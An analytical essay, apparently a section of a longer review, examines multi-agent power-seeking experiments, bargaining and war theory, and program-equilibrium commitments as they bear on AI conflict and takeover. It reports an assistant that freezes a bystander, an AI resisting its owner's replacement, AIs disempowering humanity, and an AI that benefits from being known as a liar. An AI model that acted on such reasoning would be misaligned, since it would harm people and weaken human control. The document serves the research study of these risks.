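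The experiments compare two correlations, each ranging from −1 to 1. The first is between the agents' rewards and measures how far their final goals agree. The second is between their POWERs across all states, where a state is a pair of positions, one for each agent. It is negative if states that are good for one agent's prospects tend to be bad for the other's.

The first grid has nine cells, so there are 81 pairs of positions, and the agents can pass through each other. When they always have the same reward function, their POWERs are identical in every state. H even has slightly more POWER when it is in a corner and A is in the center (0.9206) than when their positions are reversed (0.9139). This makes sense because A has learned to work around H and will use its freedom for their common goal.

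When the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between the agents' POWERs drops to about −0.5. H does best in the center with A in a corner, and in any given position, H tends to do worse when A has more options. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

A's POWER hardly depends on where H is, because A has learned exactly how the frozen H behaves and can exploit it from almost anywhere. The negative correlation therefore comes mainly from H, which would be better off if A were less free. This supports Salib less than it seems to, since the dominant agent on this grid has little reason to weaken the other one, and the weaker agent has a reason to weaken its rival but is unable to do it.

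Freezing H also makes conflict more likely. In the four-outcome world, H gained from restricting A because it couldn't predict what A would do, and that gain disappeared once H knew A's goal. Harris and Suo's H is even worse off, because it expects A to move at random and never learns otherwise. An H that adapted might lose much less from A's freedom, or it might learn to obstruct A, but the experiments can't show which.

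### How much agreement is enough?

Harris and Suo then varied how closely the agents' goals agreed, and found that the correlation between their POWERs rose to zero only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. This doesn't necessarily mean that you can stop worrying about a rival's power once it shares about a fifth of your goals.

The 0.2 threshold depends heavily on how they mixed the goals. To get a reward correlation of 0.2, they gave the two agents identical rewards in 20% of the draws and unrelated rewards in the other 80%, so no pair of agents had goals that partly agreed. The POWER of each state is therefore 0.2 times its value when the rewards are identical plus 0.8 times its value when they are unrelated. As they acknowledge, giving every pair of agents a mild concern for each other could produce the same reward correlation but a different threshold.

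They also warn that correlation is a poor measure of whether two goals are safe together. A's favorite state might be terrible for H even though their rewards agree almost everywhere else. A would head for that state, and H would suffer despite the high correlation. Conversely, two friends playing Minecraft may mostly benefit from building things together, even though only one of them can mine a particular block of gold.

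### Blocking a corridor

The second grid is a maze with 31 open cells. Harris and Suo ran every experiment on it with uncorrelated rewards, first letting the agents share a cell and then forbidding it.

| Discount rate | Correlation of POWERs, agents can overlap | Correlation of POWERs, agents can't overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

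Forbidding overlap made short-sighted agents less opposed. In one example, H sits in the same cell throughout while A is either next to it in a corridor or further away at a junction. When they could overlap, H had more POWER with A next to it (0.680) than at the junction (0.653), because A had fewer moves available in the corridor. When they couldn't, A blocked H's way, and H had less POWER with A next to it (0.640) than at the junction (0.651). A also had less POWER when the two were adjacent, so both agents benefited from keeping apart, which gave them some common interest.

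For far-sighted agents, the same rule made things worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and A can shut H inside by standing at the exit. A's POWER was highest in exactly the states where H was in the corridor and A was close enough to trap it, and H's POWER was low in those states. Signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9, which surprised the researchers. A blockade takes time to benefit A, so an agent that barely values the future has no use for one.

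This is the closest Harris and Suo come to what Salib describes. A stronger agent with an unrelated goal is better off when it can restrict a weaker one. But it happened in one corridor of one maze, and they present their results as existence proofs from examples, not as a systematic study. They also report that their choice to train H with a randomly moving A had a fairly strong effect in early tests.

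### Do these agents have independent goals?

Uncorrelated goals need not be independent in Salib's sense, and the difference matters here because of how Harris and Suo assign rewards. Each agent gets a separate random reward for every pair of positions. When A takes a step, H therefore has a new set of rewards in the cells around it, even though H hasn't moved and nothing is blocking it. In a footnote, Harris and Suo call this an indirect interaction between the agents.

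One agent can still do well while the other does badly, so most of these pairs would pass Salib's test for independence. But each agent's reward in the grids always depends on where the other one is, so neither can secure its goal by its own movements alone. It is as if the steel collector valued its steel differently depending on whether the clip maker was at the factory or the bank. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's optimizer, by contrast, could be indifferent to its neighbor's region.

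If each agent's reward depended only on its own position instead, agents that can overlap would not affect each other. Each agent's POWER would depend only on its own cell. Since the experiments cover every combination of cells, the correlation between the agents' POWERs would be exactly zero. The correlations of −0.5 on the nine-cell grid and −0.54 and −0.32 in the maze all come from rewards that depend on both positions.

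The results with overlap forbidden are harder to discount, because a blocked corridor would harm H under either kind of reward. But A probably gains from blocking largely because it has preferences about where H is. If A cared only about its own position, it might still want H out of its way, but it would have much less reason to hold H in a particular corner. Gladstone AI has published the code and invites people to design their own environments, so somebody could test this fairly easily.

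The setup is still relevant to agents with preferences about the whole world, because those include preferences about what other agents do. For example, an AI that wants to turn all the matter within reach into paper clips cares where the steel collector keeps its steel. The experiments model this kind of agent better than one that counts only its own output.

A correlation of −0.5 shows that the agents' prospects tend to move in opposite directions, but not how much either agent stands to gain. In the short-sighted example, moving A from the corridor to the junction changed H's POWER by less than 0.03. For a single agent, Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step and rewards run from 0 to 1, their POWERs differ by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. Large differences between neighboring states require a change the agent can't undo, and nothing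 in these grids can destroy an agent or permanently take anything from it. If weakening a rival took effort or carried risk, as it usually does, gains this small might not justify it.

Tarsney argues that a result can give only limited support to instrumental convergence if it rests on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment. Harris and Suo make both kinds of assumption. Thorstad distinguishes between power being useful and agents pursuing it. This distinction doesn't affect their agent A, which follows an optimal policy and so always does what best serves its reward, but trained systems might not. In a note on his site's copy of Stavrianos's post, Turner warns against thinking of reward as an incentive. He thinks it often works more like a learning rate for each piece of data, shaping the system without necessarily becoming its goal.

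### Power without goals

Later experiments mostly use empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. If four actions reliably lead to four different states, an agent choosing among them at random has an empowerment of two bits. If something blocks the agent so that all four actions lead to the same state, its empowerment is zero. Unlike POWER, empowerment doesn't require specifying a range of possible goals.

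*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a simulation of two agents joined by a tendon, each acting to maximize its empowerment, meaning its influence over its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to pull itself upright and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. In other conditions, both agents had high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent had.

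The result changed when one agent acted to maximize the other's empowerment instead of its own. Making the helper stronger then let its partner keep high empowerment in more of the conditions where the partner itself was weak. So a neighbor's strength can be a threat or an asset depending on the neighbor's goal, as in the four-outcome world. These agents seek empowerment because the experiment makes it their objective, so we learn how agents that want control behave, but not whether agents with other goals would want it. The result therefore isn't evidence for instrumental convergence.

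*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Salib's case. Its 5×5 grids contain a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that learns to help the user. The user and the bystander each get a reward for reaching their own goal cell, so one can succeed wherever the other is. They compete only because boxes, walls and other agents can get in their way. The assistant is trained without regard to the bystander's empowerment.

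They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and act on it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant acting at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
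| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Most of the results in the table seem too weak to support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that disempowerment is a general phenomenon. Their definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so an assistant that randomly raised or lowered the bystander's empowerment in each layout would score about 50%. Most of the figures are close to that, and two are well below it.

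The comparison with a random assistant also affects what counts as harm. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box alone because moving it would never help the user. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so leaving the box in place counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the assistant gains nothing from its confinement.

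The 96% result is different. An assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time did so repeatedly whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise interfering with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove that noise. Disempowering the bystander was an instrumental goal here. It involved no hostility, and the user's final goal did not conflict with the bystander's.

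But the same ability produced the lowest rate in the table, 27%, when the assistant maximized the user's empowerment. That assistant already assumed the bystander would move at random, so the movements didn't disrupt its plans and it had less reason to stop them. Similarly, in the four-outcome world, H had a reason to pin A down only until it could predict A. Even with separately achievable goals and scarce space, being able to disempower another agent easily wasn't enough to make the assistant do it. That also depended on what the assistant was optimizing and what it assumed about the other agent.

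Like Harris and Suo's H, the bystander never adapts. It plans a route to its goal and keeps trying, but can't learn to avoid the assistant or to retaliate. Experiments in which both sides learn are a better test of whether such behavior lasts.

Yang and colleagues also tied the assistant's goal to the bystander's interests by having it maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this objective on 106 layouts where an assistant maximizing only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly, so at least in these grids, some of what the bystander had lost had been going to the user.

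## When does removing a rival pay better than dividing the resources?

The bystander that Yang and colleagues' assistant froze could neither fight back nor offer a deal. If a rival can do either, an agent has to compare what it would gain by removing the rival with what it could get by sharing the resources.

### What an agent gains when a rival is gone

Suppose 100 tons of steel arrive every year, and the clip maker and the steel collector both want them. The clip maker might want the collector gone for any of these reasons:

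- It wants the steel that the collector already holds. This is a one-off gain, and buying or stealing some of the steel might do nearly as well.
- It wants the collector's share of future shipments. If they split each shipment evenly, the clip maker goes without 50 tons a year for as long as the collector exists, which could add up to far more than the steel in the yard today.
- It fears that the collector will attack. In that case the clip maker may not want the collector's steel at all, and it would be just as safe if the collector kept running but lost the ability to do harm.

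A rivalry can also spread to things that only one side can use. Joe Carlsmith points out in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that agents in a competitive environment have an incentive to control resources useful to their opponents, as well as resources useful to themselves. The clip maker has no use for the oil that keeps the collector's steel free of rust, but it might buy up the oil to weaken the collector in their dispute over steel. If they had nothing to fight over, buying the oil would only cost the clip maker money.

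### What a contest wastes

Now suppose nobody enforces any claim to the 100 tons. Each agent spends some of its own resources on trucks, guards and sabotage, and its chance of winning the whole shipment equals its share of the total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, and Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas used similar models to study conflict without property rights. If an agent spends x and its rival spends y, the agent expects to end up with

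100x/(x + y) − x

An agent gains by spending more as long as each extra unit brings in more than one extra ton of steel on average. The extra steel per unit is 100y/(x + y)², which falls to 1 when both agents spend 25. Each then wins half the time and nets 25 tons on average, but would have had 50 if they had split the shipment and spent nothing.

Neither agent can fix this by cutting its own spending. If both planned to spend only 1, either could spend 9 instead, win 90% of the time and net 81 on average, leaving the other with an average of 9. More competitors increase the waste. Ten equally matched agents would each spend 9 and net 1 on average, compared with 10 each from an equal split.

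The next table shows what happens if each unit one agent spends on fighting counts for more than a unit its rival spends.

| How much more a unit of the stronger agent's spending counts | Each agent spends | Stronger agent nets | Weaker agent nets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 times | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 82.6 | 0.8 |

An agent twice as efficient as its rival would still do better with an equal split than in the contest. An agent with a tenfold advantage would refuse an equal split, but both agents would do better with a 90 to 10 split than in the contest. So greater strength alone gives an agent a reason to demand a larger share, but not to fight instead of dividing the resources.

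The agents in the contest model can't settle, so the model can't show whether they would choose to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that economists' models of conflict generally include the trade-off between arming and consuming but no explicit decision to attack, while political scientists' models typically include the decision but not the trade-off.

### The bargaining range

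The political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), he showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to a risky and costly fight.

Suppose two agents dispute 100 units, each would win a fight half the time, and fighting would use up 10 units of each agent's resources. Each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 units from a fight, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. These splits form the bargaining range. It is 20 units wide, which is the total the two agents would use up by fighting, so the more wasteful a fight would be, the more room there is for a deal.

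This argument applies even if the agents don't like each other and share no goals. It is probably the best general reason to doubt Salib's claim that independent agents will "trivially" try to destroy one another.

However, it protects the weaker agent much less than it might seem to. If the stronger agent would win 95% of the time, it won't accept less than 85 units. The weaker agent expects 5 − 10 = −5 from a fight, so it would rather hand over everything than resist. The bargaining range therefore gives the weaker agent between 0 and 15 units. This range includes peaceful surrender, which can leave an agent about as powerless as defeat would.

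Fearon considered three reasons why rational sides might still fight: one side may know something the other doesn't, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide. He doubted that the third reason mattered much in practice, since the sides can usually compensate each other in some other way.

### Secrets and indivisible goods

Suppose the clip maker doesn't know how strong the collector is. There is a 70% chance that the collector is weak and would win half the time, and a 30% chance that it is strong and would win 80% of the time. Each agent would lose 10 units by fighting again, so a weak collector will accept 40 units and a strong one will hold out for 70.

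If the clip maker offers 70, it is certain to avoid a fight and keeps 30. If it offers 40, it keeps 60 when the collector is weak. When the collector is strong, they fight, and the clip maker expects only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. The lower offer is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 on average, so the clip maker offers 40 and accepts a 30% risk of a fight that both agents would regret. The collector can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak collector would say the same.

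Powell accepts that some wars start because the sides keep secrets from each other, but he doubts that this explains long wars. He cites Fearon's finding that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well, yet many such wars go on much longer. More information can even make war more likely. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become more confident about what Hitler wanted and was unwilling to give it to him.

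Powell also argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem rather than a separate reason for fighting. If two agents both want a mine that only one can use, they could toss a coin for it. Each would then expect 50 units, compared with 40 from fighting. But the loser of the toss would have nothing and could still expect 40 by fighting. Because the loser would gain by ignoring the result, the deal fails even though both agents wanted it beforehand.

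### A rival that is getting stronger

The same difficulty can arise when the steel is easy to divide, if one agent is gaining strength. Suppose 100 units of steel arrive in each of two periods. In the first period, the older agent would win a fight 70% of the time. By the second, the newer agent will have improved so much that the older one would win only 10% of the time. The winner of a fight gets all the steel from then on, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 units by fighting.

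If the older agent fights now, it expects

0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130

If the older agent keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 units in the first period. In the second period, the newer agent could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a fight, so it won't accept a split that leaves the older agent more than 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to the older agent, so it attacks.

Fighting now gives the newer agent 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 units on average. Both agents would prefer a deal that gave the older agent 140 units over the two periods and the newer one 60. But even if the older agent took the entire first shipment, the newer one would have to hand over 40 units in the second period, leaving it with 60 when it could keep 80 by being willing to fight. It can promise the 40 units now, but the older agent has no reason to believe it.

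The older agent attacks because its position is about to worsen sharply. If its odds were going to fall only to 30%, it could get up to 40 units in the second period, and peace could be worth up to 140. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails if the amount one side can secure by force rises in a single step by more than the total that peace would save. In the example, the amount the newer agent can secure rises by 30 units, from 50 to 80, while peace saves only the 20 units that would be lost in fighting.

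In Powell's version with no final period, fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the resources available in every later period. If that fraction is a tenth and both sides care a lot about the future, a single shift of more than about 11 percentage points in their chances of winning is enough to start a war. The same total shift can happen gradually without causing a war. An AI deciding whether to tolerate a rival may therefore care more about how fast the rival is improving than about how strong it will eventually be. An AI could also cause a sudden shift itself by building a more capable successor.

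Concessions can also shift power. Computing power helps an AI both pursue its final goal and outmaneuver a rival, so an agent that gives some up today will be weaker when the rival asks for more tomorrow. According to Powell, Fearon found in later work that this needn't lead to war. If each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, the weakening side keeps conceding because each demand leaves it no worse off than fighting would, and it could lose a great deal without a fight. War becomes possible if a single concession changes the odds sharply, as when a state gives up a mountain pass.

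### The cost of guards

An agent might also attack a rival that isn't getting stronger, because deterring that rival uses up resources every year. Suppose two equally matched agents split 100 units a year, and each uses 15 of its 50 on guards to deter the other, leaving 35 for its final goal. A fight would permanently reduce the supply to 80 units a year, but the winner would get all of it and need no guards. Each agent has an even chance of winning, so its expected share from fighting is 40 units a year. Agents that care enough about the future would prefer to fight, even though neither expects the other to attack.

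Powell shows that very patient sides will fight if fighting destroys less than their guards use up. That is the case here, because the fight destroys 20 units a year and the guards use up 30. He cites a real example, a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the expense of doing so indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

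If both agents cut their guards to 5 units, each would have 45 left and peace would again be the better option. But each would need to know that the other had made the cut, and that it could survive an attack with so few guards. An agent with modest needs might have no use for the rival's steel, but could still use less of its own by eliminating the threat once than by guarding against it forever.

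### Fear of being hit first

Two agents may also fail to agree on a division when attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose they are evenly matched if they attack at the same moment, but whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. Each could expect 65 − 10 = 55 units by attacking first. No division of 100 units gives both agents 55, so at least one of them would rather attack. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because an agent that negotiates gives the other the chance to attack first.

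A smaller advantage from attacking first can still lead to conflict if the agents are unsure of each other's intentions. If the first to attack wins 59% of the time, it expects 49 units and its victim expects 31. If both attack at once, each expects 40. An even split gives each agent 50, so an agent that is sure the other won't attack will keep the peace. But if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the other will attack, it does better by attacking. The other agent can work this out too, so each agent's fear of being attacked gives the other more reason to be afraid.

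If the first-strike advantage were five points instead of nine, an agent would strike only if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to attack. Anything that makes a surprise attack less effective, such as a backup copy stored out of reach, therefore makes both agents safer.

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling called this process the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Fearon notes that Powell denied in 1989 that it could occur between rational adversaries. In his 2006 paper, Powell says that games with both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium offer at best a weak explanation of war unless something explains why the players end up in the violent one. That seems right. With the numbers above, an attack isn't inevitable, since both agents could also rationally trust each other. But it would take little suspicion to tip them into fighting, and two AIs that different companies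 trained in secret might have trouble reducing their suspicion below 10%.

### Trade with a weaker rival

Removing a rival also destroys a possible trading partner. The usual argument for trade is comparative advantage. Even if one party is better at everything, both can gain if each concentrates on the tasks for which it gives up less other output than its partner would.

For example, a strong AI can make 100 clips or refine 10 kilograms of steel in an hour, while a weak AI can make 10 clips or refine 5 kilograms. The strong AI gives up 10 clips for every kilogram it refines, but the weak AI gives up only 2. Both gain if the strong AI buys steel from the weak one for between 2 and 10 clips per kilogram. At 5 clips per kilogram, the strong AI gets 50 kilograms, which take the weak AI ten hours to refine, for 250 clips. It would have given up 500 clips to refine that steel itself, so it gains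 250.

This shows that trading with the weak AI is better than leaving it alone, but not that it is better than replacing it. If the strong AI could run a copy of itself on the weak AI's chips and electricity, the copy would make 1,000 clips in those ten hours, 750 more than the strong AI gains by trading. Comparative advantage gives the strong AI a reason to trade, but the weak AI is safe only if the strong AI would lose the equivalent of at least 750 clips by taking over its hardware.

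If the weak AI used electricity worth more than its work, the strong AI could gain by turning it off, even without a copy to replace it, provided the strong AI could get the electricity. Human trading partners usually face a milder version of this problem, because a buyer can't use a supplier's food to make a copy of themselves.

Taking resources by force may still be a bad idea. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that Sharadin objects to predictions of AI takeover partly because the expected losses from disempowering humanity could exceed the benefits. They reply that a sufficiently superior AI should find disempowering humanity easy, and so would lose little by doing it. Sharadin and his critics could both be right about different cases because, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued, trade stops being better than force once one agent is much more powerful than the other.

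### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) work out when trade might keep the peace between humans and AIs. They study AIs that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and are moderately powerful. A moderately powerful AI has some chance of escaping or defeating human control but would run a real risk by trying.

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes humans and AIs toward conflict. An AI is its owner's property, and if its goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would gain by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI has a reason to resist, and the police and perhaps the armed forces would take the owner's side. Each side also has a reason to make any attack decisive, because a half-defeated opponent can regroup and retaliate. In their model, humans and AIs therefore each choose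 between attacking to permanently disempower the other side and ignoring it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if they had ignored one another. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with numbers that Salib and Goldstein chose for illustration. They acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, such as those of an assurance game, where each side prefers peace if it can count on the other. They use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such game to escape.

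One possible remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans would then exploit the AIs without destroying them. Humans would get 3,500 and the AIs 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 the AIs would get by rebelling. But this depends on the exact payoffs. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough for both sides, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AIs to ignoring them. Humans might also take the right away later, especially if they saw the AIs becoming more powerful.

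Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, all of which corporations already have. They don't expect a contract against attacking to work, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each side gains 3 from every such deal, so after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

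They support this with evidence about humans. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but it may not apply to AI agents, which, unlike people, could run copies of themselves on their trading partners' hardware.

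### Does the remedy work?

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the paper as one of the first explicit game-theoretic analyses of humans and AGIs (AIs at least as capable as humans across most work). The post finds almost no others, so there are few models to compare this one with. Some of the model's weaknesses are visible from its own numbers.

Trade makes peace an equilibrium in this game, but both sides attacking is still one too, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Trade therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where Schelling's reciprocal fear could matter. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, either one does better by attacking once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold rises to about 83%. More trade makes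 peace more robust, but the two sides still need some trust even with contract rights.

Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. That is true only if the discounting is very mild, because discounting by a fixed percentage limits the total gains from trade, however long it continues. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the last, an endless series of deals that starts at 3 is worth 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 needed to beat attacking. Trade can beat attacking only if the discount is less than 0.06% per deal. That allows a discount of about 20% a year with one deal a day, but only about 3% with one deal a week. A small chance before each deal that the relationship will end for some other reason has the same effect as discounting. The remedy therefore works best for patient agents that trade often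 and expect to go on trading.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the two sides also need to expect trade to continue with no known final round. If they knew when trade would end, either side might do better by attacking shortly before then.

A more serious problem is that Salib and Goldstein's game gives an attacker a single payoff of 5,000, whereas trading partners can go on earning forever. In Powell's model, the winner takes the loser's resources and benefits from them in every later period. Suppose trade raises total yearly output from 100 to 120 units and each side gets 60. If the stronger side would win a war 90% of the time and the war would destroy a tenth of the original output, it can expect 0.9 × 90 = 81 units a year by fighting, which is better than 60 however patient it is. Both sides would still do better with a 90 to 30 split than with war, so trade leaves room for peace,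 but on much worse terms for the weaker side than the equal gains in Salib and Goldstein's game.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest that trade avoids the danger of a rising rival, because both sides gain from trading. Under Powell's condition, this depends on how much they gain. In the example of the older and newer agents, peace was worth at most 120 to the older agent, and fighting was worth 130. If trade added 10 units in each period, peace could be worth up to 140, and the older agent would have a reason not to attack. If trade added only 3 units in each period, peace would be worth at most 126, and the older agent would still attack.

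The game is about humans and AIs, but Salib and Goldstein note that if rival groups of humans each aligned an AI with their own narrow interests, those AIs would also be in conflict. Contract rights could help two such AIs too, as long as a court was strong enough to make either one pay its debts.

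## Can agents with different goals make agreements that hold?

Two AIs that no court can control would need some other reason to rely on each other's promises. They might have one because a program, unlike a human, can show another program the code that determines what it will do.

An unbreakable promise to cooperate no matter what wouldn't help much. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. So if the clip maker binds itself to cooperate, the steel collector does best by defecting. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the general point that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

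Each agent's promise therefore has to depend on the other's, which looks circular. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Howard studied conditional commitments in 1971, but in his games only one player at a time could make its choice conditional. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how both players could do this at once.

### Programs that read each other's code

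In Tennenholtz's version of the game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. Both players could, for example, submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses this rule as its starting point.

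1. Each program compares the two texts, finds that they match, and cooperates. Both players get 2.
2. Suppose the collector submits any other program instead. The clip maker's program finds a mismatch and defects.
3. The collector now gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so it would have done better to leave its program alone.

Neither player can gain by changing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Each would still prefer a payoff of 3, but neither can get it, because the other's program cooperates only with a program that also cooperates. The players can therefore cooperate without a court, a shared goal or any prospect of meeting again.

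Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since nobody can get a payoff of more than 1 against such a program. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

### Cooperating without identical code

Exact matching is fragile because an extra space or a renamed variable makes two otherwise identical programs defect. Programs from two different companies would almost never match.

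One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, two such programs will cooperate if they search for a proof for long enough, even if their code looks quite different. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, a proof does exist, so the programs find it and cooperate.

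*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) warns that proof-based programs are vulnerable to exploitation and sensitive to how the code represents things. If the proof system is sound, though, the basic version can cooperate with a defector only if the code it reads differs from the code the defector runs.

Programs can also reach cooperation by simulating each other. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. Without ε, two copies of the program would simulate each other forever. If ε is 5%, each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain stops after 20 levels on average. The program at the last level cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice.

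A program that always defects can exploit this one 5% of the time. The defector's average payoff is then 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, much less than the 2 it could get by cooperating. A greater danger is a program that can detect when it is being simulated, because it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. DiGiovanni and Clifton's simulating programs hide the level of simulation for this reason.

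### Secrets that are dangerous to share

Deals can also fail because one side knows something the other doesn't. For example, the clip maker offered 40 out of 100 units to a collector, not knowing that the collector was strong and expected to get 70 by fighting.

The strong collector could let the clip maker inspect it, but an inspection might reveal too much. Suppose it would also show which of two buildings holds the collector's only backup. If the clip maker attacked the right building, it would gain 15 units and the collector would lose 40. If it attacked the wrong one, it would lose 25. Without an inspection, the clip maker would have to guess and would lose 5 units on average, so it leaves both buildings alone. After an inspection, it would offer the collector 70 units and then destroy the backup, leaving the collector with 30. The collector does better by refusing the inspection and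 fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a war between two countries that has the same structure.

They propose that agents put conditions on what they disclose as well as on what they do. The collector's program would allow the inspection only if the clip maker's program was going to accept a 70–30 split and leave the backup alone. The collector would get as much as it expected from fighting, and the clip maker would get 30 units instead of 10.

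DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such programs, agents can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium as long as each expects at least as much as it could secure if all the others punished it. If every agent submits the expected program, they all share their secrets and carry out the deal. If one submits a different program, the others share their secrets only among themselves and punish that agent.

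Their practical version uses simulation, so it is slightly exploitable. By their formula, if the largest possible payoff is 100 and ε is 1%, an agent can gain at most about 2 by deviating.

Some agents would rather not be transparent, because being known to be honest can leave them worse off. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one. If it can't tell which it faces, it will raid the fields but leave the castle standing. An AI that is known never to lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The AI therefore loses the castle half the time. If the AI is known to lie, the attacker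 can't rely on what it says and raids the fields every time, which may be a smaller loss on average.

### Can an agent prove what it will do?

All these schemes assume that an agent can show that the code it shares controls its behavior. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this requirement an obstacle, and say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and commitment abilities their framework needs. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in a huge number of learned parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained AIs will be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

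Sharing code can also expose secrets in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agents have agreed to disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. This protects the secrets, but each copy still has to understand the other agent's code.

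In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, rational agents end up in a conflict they would all prefer to avoid only because of private information, an inability to commit, or a failure to coordinate on a settlement. The first two reasons are Fearon's. The post is part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a sequence on preventing costly conflict between AGIs.

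Advanced AIs might overcome the first two problems by inspecting copies of each other, or by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton gives three reasons why they still might not:

- Making a transparent successor may take time, and an agent that spends that time could fall dangerously far behind its rivals.
- AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect another AI or redesign themselves.
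- Some agents may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run expensive simulations of them.

The first two reasons apply mainly while AIs are developing quickly, which is also when a sudden shift in power could give one of them a reason to attack. Partly improving agents' ability to commit might even make things worse, because an agent whose threats are more credible may make more of them.

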